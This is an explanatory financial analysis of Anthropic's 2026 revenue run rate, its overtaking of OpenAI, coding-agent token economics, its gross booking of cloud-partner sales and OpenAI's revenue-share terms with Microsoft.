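Few of Anthropic's customers have agreed to keep buying at the pace used to calculate its run rate. Much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

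Metered use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. If the same proportions held in October, strict annual recurring revenue, which counts only subscriptions, would be about $17 billion of the $81 billion. Many subscribers can also cancel month to month.

A run rate counts one-off work as if it would repeat all year. Suppose a bank pays $2 million in October to have Claude translate an old payments system into a modern programming language. The job adds $26 million to Anthropic's run rate, even if the bank buys nothing in November.

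Anthropic may turn away some of the customers who contribute to its revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue over the nine months. The same share of October's run rate would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

Dependence on large customers is another weakness. The five biggest supplied about a quarter of revenue over the nine months, although none exceeded 10% and their combined share fell to 21% in the third quarter. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new model does a task better. It cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

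So far, though, the revenue lost from departing customers has been small compared with the increased spending of those who stayed. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as a group, even counting those who left. That is strong evidence of demand, but AI agents went from novelty to routine in many software teams during that year, a change that customers can't repeat every year.

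The filing also lists Anthropic's remaining performance obligations, the accounting term for future revenue under contract. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that these combine deferred revenue, which is mostly money customers have paid in advance, with amounts that customers cannot cancel and Anthropic has yet to book. The total rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September, while revenue rose 47% that quarter.

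Anthropic expects to recognize about 75% of September's $13.8 billion in unfulfilled contracts as revenue within twelve months, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic未履行合同金额138亿美元，预计未来12个月确认75%* (2026). That is $10.4 billion, or about 15% of the $71 billion run rate on the same date. The other $61 billion or so depends on customers continuing to choose Claude.

Anthropic has been trying to raise the contracted part of its revenue. Kahn reports that it offers large customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend they cannot cancel. These deals make future revenue more certain, but the discount lowers the run rate unless the customer also uses more tokens.

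## How Anthropic passed OpenAI

Anthropic passed OpenAI because of its pay-by-use customers, who can leave at short notice. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than twice Anthropic's. By early April 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was higher, and it also booked more revenue than OpenAI in the quarter that followed.

Anthropic passed OpenAI in less time than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had allowed. In December 2025, he called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI's modeling had pointed to August 2026, according to SaaStr (2026), a publication for software executives.

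### The run rates side by side

Anthropic tends to publish its run rate when it raises money. In one such announcement, Anthropic (2025) reported more than $5 billion for August 2025. OpenAI publishes its run rate less often, so its column below relies more on press reports. The latest of these is EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The mid-2025 row comes from a newsletter by Palazzolo and Efrati for The Information.

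| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion | SaaStr |
| Mid-2025 | $4 billion | $10 billion | The Information |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | $13 billion | Anthropic; You and Bye |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $20–21 billion | Willison; SaaStr; You and Bye |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | about $23 billion | Willison; PYMNTS |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | – | SaaStr |
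| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion | $24 billion | Willison; SaaStr |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | just over $30 billion | Willison; DigitalToday |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | You and Bye |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | about $50 billion | TMTPost; EconoTimes |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | about $50 billion | EconoTimes; EconoTimes |

Two of OpenAI's entries are estimates. The February figure is four times its first-quarter revenue. The October figure is based on the run rate at the end of September and the end of November, about $50 billion both times, on the assumption that it didn't change in between.

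OpenAI's revenue run rate was six times Anthropic's at the end of 2024 and two and a half times Anthropic's by the middle of 2025. The ratio fell only slightly in the second half of that year. Most of the change came in the first five months of 2026, when Anthropic's run rate grew fivefold, adding $38 billion, while OpenAI's grew by half, adding about $10 billion.

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, almost level with Anthropic's $71 billion. On 8 October, another report put OpenAI's figure far lower, and AI stocks fell (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, gives the revised figure as $50 billion and attributes part of the change to different accounting treatment.

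OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion fits a run rate of $50 billion much better than one of $70 billion. At $70 billion, September sales would have been $5.8 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is less per month than OpenAI averaged in the spring, yet it was telling investors in August that its growth had accelerated. At $50 billion, September sales would have been $4.2 billion and the two months before would have averaged $2.9 billion, which is consistent with a run rate of just over $40 billion in August. So the $70 billion figure either included sales that OpenAI doesn't book as its own revenue or was wrong.

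### Two crossings, one quarter apart

Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion on 12 February and had passed $30 billion by 6 April. If it grew by a steady percentage in between, it passed OpenAI's $24 billion around 21 March. The exact day would be a guess even without the April dispute over how each company counts cloud sales.

Anthropic passed OpenAI in recognized revenue later. PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal's August report, put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, 18% more than in the first quarter. That implies $5.7 billion for the first quarter, when Anthropic booked $4.7 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

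| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's revenue as a multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.83 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.72 |
| Third | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion | 1.70 |

Either company can be ranked first for the first quarter, depending on whether the measure is total revenue or run rate. If Anthropic moved ahead around 21 March, OpenAI had been selling more on all but about the last ten days, and its revenue for the quarter was about $1 billion higher. Quarterly accounts would therefore have shown OpenAI well ahead just as Anthropic was announcing a run rate 25% higher.

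OpenAI's May run rate matches its accounts less closely than Anthropic's does. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue times four is $26.8 billion, but the run rate reported in May was $30 billion or more. The May figure dates from two weeks after the middle of the quarter, and revenue growing 18% a quarter rises less than 3% in that time, so timing explains little of the gap. As with the $70 billion, the May figure may have included money that OpenAI doesn't book as revenue. Using $26.8 billion instead would widen Anthropic's lead.

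### Why coding agents bring in so much money

The Journal attributed the second-quarter result to slowing growth at ChatGPT and the continued success of Claude Code, PYMNTS reported. The two companies already relied on different sources of income in mid-2025. Virtually all of OpenAI's revenue then came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while most of Anthropic's came from developers who bought API access to models that were good at writing and fixing code, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in The Information.

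The difference matters because of how an agent works. Suppose someone asks Claude a 500-token question and gets a 500-token answer. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes, so the exchange costs 1.5 cents.

Now suppose a programmer asks an agent such as Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and works in small steps, such as opening a file or running a test. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software sends it the whole record each time, plus perhaps 2,000 tokens of new material. By the fortieth step, the model has processed 2.36 million tokens and generated about 20,000. At list prices, the job costs $12.30, about 800 times as much as the question.

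Real bills are usually lower, because Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently read. If that text cost a tenth of the list price, the bug fix would cost about $2, or 140 times as much as the question. The step counts and lengths here are invented, but in general, doubling the number of steps more than doubles the cost at list price, because the model rereads a longer record with each extra step.

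Extra use like this raises the seller's costs but not its revenue when customers pay a flat subscription. With metered pricing, which accounts for most of Anthropic's sales, it raises revenue immediately. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that customers are deploying more agents, the agents complete more steps, and each task takes more tokens. Anthropic's revenue from a customer can therefore multiply without a new contract or additional users.

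Companies accept this because the alternative is paying for a programmer's time. If an hour costs an employer $100, a $12 job that saves half an hour is worth buying, even after a few failed attempts. Code is also easier to check than most office work. A company can run its tests on the agent's changes and find many of the mistakes within minutes, whereas an error in a contract or a market analysis may take months to show up.

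The case is weaker when customers don't track their total bill. Rolfes gave Morningstar the example of Uber, which he said had balked at the size of its bill. He expects Anthropic to move eventually toward charging per completed task, which would make bills easier to predict but weaken the link between longer agent runs and higher revenue.

### How much of the growth was Claude Code

In mid-2025, it was unclear whether Claude Code would matter this much. Cursor, both a large Anthropic customer and a rival, had just hired away the product's leaders. Palazzolo and Efrati suggested that Claude Code might not deliver the $15 billion in 2027 revenue that Anthropic was projecting from Claude enterprise subscriptions. In the same newsletter, however, they argued for taking both companies' forecasts seriously, including an optimistic combined projection of $85 billion for 2027. By You and Bye's figures,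 the companies' combined run rate had passed that level by August 2026.

Claude Code's revenue run rate reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, more than double its January level, SaaStr reported. Business subscriptions quadrupled over the same weeks. SaaStr also credited Claude Code with 4% of all public commits, or saved changes to code, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Claude Code therefore accounted for at least $1.25 billion, or a quarter, of the increase in Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion to $14 billion. It is harder to determine how much of the rest, which includes sales to Cursor and similar products, came from coding. Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst for Anthropic's growth, but the figure he cites for it is from February, before Anthropic's run rate more than tripled to $47 billion. Coding is still the best explanation for the spring growth, because it fits the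 timing, the pricing and the Journal's reporting.

### A few thousand companies against 900 million people

More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. That is an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%, an average of roughly $230 each a year.

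The large accounts vary widely in how much they pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that more than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million and about 250 paid over $10 million.

Their number has grown quickly for at least two years. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its count of accounts worth more than $100,000 had risen nearly sevenfold in a year. It then had over 300,000 business customers. According to Rolfes, more than 1,000 customers were spending at an annualized rate of over $1 million in April 2026. The 1,900 in September met a stricter standard, because they had actually paid that much over twelve months.

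OpenAI relies much more on consumers. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in the spring, while Anthropic's consumer audience was roughly 5% of that, according to SaaStr. Businesses supplied a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The rest was about $14 billion a year at April's run rate, or about $16 per weekly user, including those who don't pay.

Anthropic may have passed OpenAI among business customers before it passed it overall. Business sales made up about 80% of Anthropic's total, which would put them at an annual rate of $7.2 billion at the end of 2025. SaaStr puts the business share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue at around 30%, or about $6 billion of $20 billion. These percentages are too rough to settle which company was ahead that December, but they show that the two were already close.

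Survey evidence supports this. In November 2025, Menlo Ventures asked 495 people who make buying decisions at large American organizations about their spending. From their answers, it estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and 54% of spending in the coding category. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which describes the survey, warns that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The estimates also depend on respondents knowing how their employers' spending was divided, and few executives know that offhand.

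Payment records avoid both problems. Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company, uses its customers' transactions to compile an AI Index, which shows the share of those customers that pay each AI company. But a firm with one subscription counts the same as one spending $10 million, and a firm that gets Claude through a cloud provider may appear only as that provider's customer. For a company with Anthropic's revenue mix, such data is a better guide to how widely its products are spreading than to its revenue.

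### OpenAI's recovery and its stall

OpenAI had its own coding agent, Codex, well before the summer. SaaStr reported that Codex had two million weekly users in early April, five times as many as three months earlier, and that the number was growing 70% a month. User counts don't measure revenue, but Codex gave OpenAI a product that consumes tokens in the same way as Claude Code.

OpenAI also competed on terms. Both companies give discounts, but Anthropic was strict with customers who had used up the tokens they had bought, which left room for OpenAI to be more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. This is a risky time to be strict, because a company that runs out of tokens early, as ServiceNow did with its annual budget, is one of the heaviest users and has the most to gain from moving some of its work elsewhere.

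Helped by newer models and enterprise products, OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's, which rose 47%. Business customers brought in more than half of OpenAI's revenue that quarter, earlier than the company had projected, and Blake lists coding agents among the reasons. If the business share was still a little over 40% in the second quarter, OpenAI's business revenue rose from about $2.8 billion to $5 billion in three months, and its consumer revenue rose from about $3.9 billion to $5 billion. Most of OpenAI's growth would then have come from business customers, the group that had put Anthropic ahead.

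The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that before the listing, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, and other executives briefed major investors and tried to calm their concerns about slowing growth in the third quarter. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI still grew in dollars that quarter, from $4.9 billion to about $7 billion, but it stopped growing in proportional terms.

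Anthropic's growth in October alone widened its run-rate lead over OpenAI from about $21 billion to about $31 billion. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the fourth quarter, which implies an outlook of around $62 billion. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected in October and November, which the Journal's sources blamed on a weak debut for its GPT-6.2 models.

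The lead has therefore changed with the models each company was selling. OpenAI's growth sped up after its July releases and stalled after a disappointing release. Mowshowitz partly attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter to its models. The series gives no reason to think Anthropic's spring 2026 lead is permanent.

### Cheaper models

A customer can also keep its agents and send the easier work to a less expensive model. The leaders' falling share of tokens on OpenRouter suggests that many developers do this. Vercel, whose software helps developers build websites, sees something similar on its platform. In its July data, the average price per token was down 13.6%, Rolfes told Morningstar. That drop could have come from sellers cutting their prices, buyers choosing cheaper models, or both.

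Spending on Vercel's platform still rose 37%, because customers used 59% more tokens. With prices down 13.6%, use had to rise only 16% for spending to stay level. Rolfes calls this the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. He thinks Anthropic's revenue can grow despite falling prices in the same way. The Vercel numbers support only part of that, since Rolfes doesn't say how much of the extra spending went to Anthropic. A developer who moves routine work to an open-weight model and triples its use adds to the total without adding to Anthropic's revenue.

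### A one-off jump or continuing growth

You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together to set aside the competition between them. Anthropic started far behind, so part of its growth was catching up. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and then another 3.5-fold by late August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Growth normally slows as a business gets larger, but here it had sped up two years in a row.

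They offer two explanations for this. In the first, coding agents became useful enough around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model, that customers adopted them and revenue jumped. OpenAI had a similar jump earlier. GPT-3 was a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualized revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold the next year. If coding agents follow that pattern, the rapid growth will end once most software teams have adopted them.

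In the second reading, growth continues because AI is on its way to automating much of the economy and has no single market to saturate. The two readings are closer than they sound. You and Bye point out that a long rise can consist of several S-curves, each of which starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off. Coding agents could produce one curve, and agents that handle large projects on their own or do other white-collar work could produce the next.

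How long revenue can keep rising depends on whether it comes from better models or from more people adopting existing ones. Adoption slows sharply after a few years. Better models can keep revenue rising for longer, provided that each improvement brings in new uses and doesn't just make the old ones cheaper. You and Bye say that both have mattered and don't choose between the two explanations.

To show how unusual the current pace is, they extend it. Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold in two years and a thousandfold in six, when it would be about the size of today's world economy. They call this a very naive calculation and don't offer it as a forecast. It implies that within six years either the growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

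The figures since August slightly favor the first reading. Growth of 3.5 times in under eight months is a pace of about seven times a year. From mid-August to the end of October, the combined run rate rose from $105 billion to about $131 billion, a pace of slightly less than three times a year. That is a steep slowdown, but growth is still at about its 2024 pace. All of October's increase came from Anthropic.

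If combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if the models stop improving at that point. Reaching that level from October's $131 billion would require revenue to grow at a pace of 2.7 times a year, slightly faster than October's pace of 2.6.

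## Anthropic's sales through cloud companies

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep part of the price. Anthropic books the full price as revenue, which is why Efrati and Palazzolo called its May figure somewhat inflated. By a rough calculation from the share filing, the partners kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, and their cut seems to have more than doubled since.

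### One sale, booked two ways

Take an insurer that wants Claude to summarize claim files. It could open an account with Anthropic, but it already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud, so its security staff know the supplier and its accountants pay a single monthly bill. It therefore uses Claude through Bedrock, the platform on which Amazon sells AI models to businesses, according to Fortune (2026). The sale then goes like this:

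1. The insurer's software sends a claim file to Claude through Amazon's cloud and gets a summary back.
2. Amazon counts the tokens and adds the charge to the insurer's monthly bill.
3. The insurer pays Amazon.
4. Amazon keeps its cut and passes the rest to Anthropic.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's customers owed it $909 million. Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of that on its behalf, up from 42% a year earlier. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, reports these figures from a confidential draft of the share filing that Reuters obtained in September 2026. Anthropic warned in the draft that a dispute or delay in collecting these payments could hurt its cash flow, even where it has its own contract with the customer.

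Suppose the insurer's bill is $100, Amazon's cut is $25 and the computing costs Anthropic $40. Anthropic could record the sale in two ways:

| | Booked gross | Booked net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Amazon's cut, as an expense | $25 | – |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Left for Anthropic | $35 | $35 |
| Left, as a share of revenue | 35% | 47% |

Gross booking makes Anthropic's revenue a third higher and its profit margin lower, though its profit is $35 either way. An investor who values companies at ten times their revenue would pay $1,000 for the business if it books sales gross and $750 if it books them net. The difference is smaller for a company that also sells directly. If Anthropic sold another $100 of Claude without a partner, its total revenue would be $200 gross or $175 net, a gap of 14%.

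Anthropic uses the first column, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) confirmed from the October filing in *Anthropic, First Read*. OpenAI uses the second column when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

### Who counts as the seller

Under the US revenue standard, ASC 606, Anthropic can book the full price as principal only if it controls the service before the customer receives it. Control can be hard to pin down, especially for a digital service, so the standard lists three signs of it:

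- main responsibility for delivering what the customer bought
- the risk of paying for stock that nobody buys
- freedom to set the price

For example, a travel website that takes $200 for a hotel room and keeps $30 is normally an agent. It records $30 of revenue, while the hotel records $200 of revenue and a $30 commission as an expense. If the website had bought the room in advance and could set its own price, it would be the principal. It would record $200 of revenue, and the hotel would record only the $170 that the website paid.

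Anthropic considers itself the seller and Amazon an intermediary because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service, according to 龙's account of the draft filing. Enterprise DNA reported that Anthropic also told CNBC its cloud partners are distribution channels, not resellers.

Two other facts support Anthropic. Its own computing bill includes the cost of serving customers who come through partners, according to filing text quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). Anthropic has also promised the three cloud companies minimum payments for computing, so it risks paying for capacity it doesn't use, much as a shop risks being left with unsold stock.

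The argument against Anthropic is that the cloud company has much of the contact with the customer. In the example, the insurer deals with Amazon, pays it, uses its machines, and would probably call it first if the service went down. McKenna, the accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Her point is that the answer involves judgment, so a reader can't treat one company's gross revenue and another's net revenue as the same measure. She doesn't call Anthropic's choice wrong. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, described accounting to Axios as "more of an art than a science".

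Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that US rules permit both methods. Each is right only for a particular kind of contract, and on the public facts, Anthropic has the stronger case. Price, delivery and the cost of delivery all suggest that it is the principal, while Amazon's case rests mostly on billing and hosting, which an agent can also handle. The contracts could still change that conclusion, for example if they let a partner set its own prices for Claude.

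The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company about it. Anthropic listed on 19 November, so its correspondence should appear no earlier than mid-December. The letters should show whether SEC staff questioned the gross treatment and, if so, how Anthropic defended it.

### How much the partners keep

Sales through cloud companies made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, 龙 reports. The share then leveled off at 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

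The share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud companies may have fallen since then. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) put it at more than 40% and link to a 44% figure in November's amended filing, but they don't say what period that figure covers. If it covers the nine months to September, the third-quarter share was only about 40%, and Anthropic's direct sales were growing faster than its sales through partners.

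Anthropic includes its payments to partners in a broader expense line called "sales, marketing and partnerships", which came to $43 million in 2024, $568 million in 2025 and $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. Haranas quotes Anthropic's explanation that the latest rise came mainly from "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners". That figure is the increase over the first half of 2025, though his headline gives it as the total. The whole expense line was only $120 million in that earlier period, so partner fees for the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion.

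| Period | Sales through cloud companies | Fees to partners | Fees per dollar of those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $124 million | $1–10 million | 1–8 cents |
| 2025 | $2.16 billion | about $351 million | 16 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $7.8 billion | $2.7–2.8 billion | about 35 cents |

The 2025 figures are Reuters' calculations, as reported by 龙. The range for 2024 is wide because two sources imply different figures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, which summarizes a February 2026 report in The Information, gives roughly $1.3 million. But Anthropic reported that fees rose by $341 million in 2025, and subtracting that from the 2025 total of $351 million leaves about $10 million for 2024.

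The 35 cents may slightly overstate the cloud companies' cut, because Anthropic's "channel partners" may also include the consulting firms that help businesses install Claude. Anthropic set aside an initial $100 million for training and joint marketing with such firms in 2026. Even if the fees included that whole sum, the cloud companies' cut would be at least 33 cents. It would fall back to 16 cents only if other partners had received more than half of all the fees.

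Anthropic hasn't published the formula for its partners' cut, but it tells investors that the expense may vary with the terms of its partner agreements and "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". The link to delivery cost would make sense if partners receive a share of the profit on each sale instead of a fixed share of the price. Suppose a partner takes half of what remains after computing costs. If a $100 sale costs $68 to serve, the partner gets $16. If better chips and software cut that cost to $30, the partner gets $35. Anthropic's computing costs did fall sharply relative to revenue over this period. Semafor reports that the percentages differ between partners, so a shift in sales toward a partner with a higher rate could also explain part of the rise.

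Anthropic books these sales gross, so this change doesn't affect its revenue figure. At the 2025 rate, partners would have kept about $1.3 billion of their first-half sales, but they kept about $1.5 billion more. That extra amount raised Anthropic's expenses, whereas it would have reduced revenue if the company had booked the sales net.

Older estimates of the effect are therefore too low for 2026. In the summer, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. That was right for 2025, when fees were 8% of total revenue, but fees rose to about 17% in the first half of 2026. The Information's February forecast of $1.9 billion in fees for all of 2026 was also too low, because Anthropic paid more than that in six months. If partners keep handling about 40% of sales and taking 35 cents per dollar, fees for 2026 will exceed even the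 $6.4 billion forecast for 2027.

OpenAI overestimated how much of Anthropic's reported revenue goes to cloud partners. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was closer to $22 billion on a comparable basis, Enterprise DNA reported. If partners handled 48% of sales, they would have to keep 56 cents of each dollar of those sales to account for the $8 billion difference. If they kept 35 cents, the difference would be about $5 billion.

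Outsiders can't check any one partner's terms. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI companies' disclosures, complain that Anthropic doesn't reveal how much it pays each cloud company or how much it earns through each. This matters more because Anthropic, as principal, counts the insurer as its customer. If the cloud companies were the principals, they would be Anthropic's customers, and the three would supply about 37% of its first-half revenue after their cuts. An investor would want to know each one's share, because losing one partner's cooperation could cost Anthropic far more than losing any single user of Claude.

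### Partners with several roles

Anthropic's cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also own shares in it, supply its computing, buy its models for their own use and compete with it. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026, with up to $15 billion more available, EconoTimes reported. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion in further financing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that Anthropic has promised the three companies at least $276.2 billion for computing over the next decade.

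Amazon's and Google's investments don't give them control of Anthropic. Shortly before the listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's projected stake exceeds the 12% cap in its agreement, but Amazon can waive the cap.

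Cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic acknowledged in the draft filing that this could affect how much computing they give it and how hard they promote Claude. Google, for example, decides how prominently to offer Claude to customers who might otherwise buy its own Gemini models. Anthropic also presents the partnerships as an advantage in the filing, because the cloud companies' sales forces already reach businesses that it would struggle to reach alone.

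Zinner reports that Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, although Anthropic says it has exceeded them so far. If the targets use reported revenue, a $100 sale through Google's cloud adds the full $100 toward them, including the part Google keeps.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If those agreements cover sales of Claude, Anthropic could record revenue from a customer like the insurer while Amazon kept the cash as loan repayment.

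### Is the money circular?

Critics call arrangements like these circular because the same money can leave a company as an investment and come back as sales. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (May 2026), citing The Information, reported that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years, while Google's parent, Alphabet, would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's spending would be more than 40% of the future cloud revenue Google had under contract. The filing gives a much lower minimum for Google, about $121 billion over seven years, but Zinner cautions that the two figures may not cover the same agreements.

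In the simplest version, Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends the money on Google's cloud. Google then reports $10 billion of new cloud revenue without finding an outside customer. If investors value Anthropic more highly because it has more computing power, Google also gains on its Anthropic shares.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic stake than from its whole advertising business. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, asks how much of Anthropic's spending goes to its own investors. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the partners' growth depends on their own money. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that the missing disclosures make the whole AI market more opaque and financially fragile.

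This loop inflates Google's revenue, not Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue would be circular only if the partners' money were buying Claude. Some of it is, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Claude themselves or build it into their products. The amount is undisclosed, but Anthropic's five largest customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic counts partners' own purchases the same way as other customers', the three partners together bought at most that much, and probably less. The limit is higher for 2025, when two unnamed customers alone supplied 12% each.

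The reply to critics about the rest is that end customers pay for it. The insurer's $100 comes from selling insurance, not from Amazon, even though Amazon may end up with most of it by taking $25 as its cut and up to $40 for computing. The May count measures what customers spend, which is just as real when the supplier owns part of the seller.

The separate criticism that Anthropic depends on investors' money was stronger a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.2 billion and spent about $2.3 billion on computing, so investors had to cover the difference, and some of them also supplied the computing. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and $2.7–2.8 billion on partner fees. Customers' payments covered both and left about $4.6 billion for salaries and other costs.

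That could reverse if customers cut their spending. Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies their minimum payments. If it still met the conditions for Amazon's and Google's remaining financing, it could use that money to make the payments, and the two companies would then be funding their own sales.

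## OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

OpenAI owes Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, including revenue from sales that Microsoft had no part in. When someone subscribes to ChatGPT on OpenAI's website for $20 a month, OpenAI owes Microsoft $4 of that. Amazon and Google, by contrast, take a share only of the Claude sales that go through them.

### From the first deal to the cap

Under a partnership that began in 2019, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and the cloud servers to train and run its models. Microsoft (2026) reported in its accounts for the year to June 2026 that it had committed $13 billion and paid in $11.9 billion of it. In return, the original agreement entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to The Information. For three years Microsoft was also the only cloud company allowed to sell OpenAI's language models to other businesses.

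A fifth of OpenAI's revenue is now a very large sum. While negotiating new terms with Microsoft in 2025, OpenAI told some shareholders that it would pay commercial partners, chiefly Microsoft, about 8% of its revenue by the end of the decade, down from just under 20% in 2025. The Information put the difference at more than $50 billion through 2030.

OpenAI did not get a lower revenue-share rate when it completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, which left Microsoft with about 27% of the new for-profit company. Under the main terms, published in OpenAI (2025), the revenue share would last until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI would make the payments "over a longer period of time". It also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's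 cloud, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

That announcement gave no final year. *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032* (Lahiri, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the 20% share would run until 2032, two years longer than before, with some payments due in the later years.

The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, three weeks before the 89% article, and both published the same text (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI still pays the same percentage, but the payments now run only through 2030 and have a total cap. They are also "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) reads as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI can no longer end the payments by building a sufficiently capable model.

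| Terms | Rate | Payments end | Cap | Clouds that could sell OpenAI's models through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | 20% | 2030 | none | Azure |
| October 2025 | 20% | when a panel verifies AGI, or reportedly 2032 | none | Azure |
| April 2026 | 20% | 2030 | reportedly $38 billion | any |

The terms in the last column mattered to OpenAI because many large companies prefer to buy through the cloud they already use. The 2025 terms let OpenAI offer products other than its API on any cloud, and it soon tested the limits of those terms. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use large amounts of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers.

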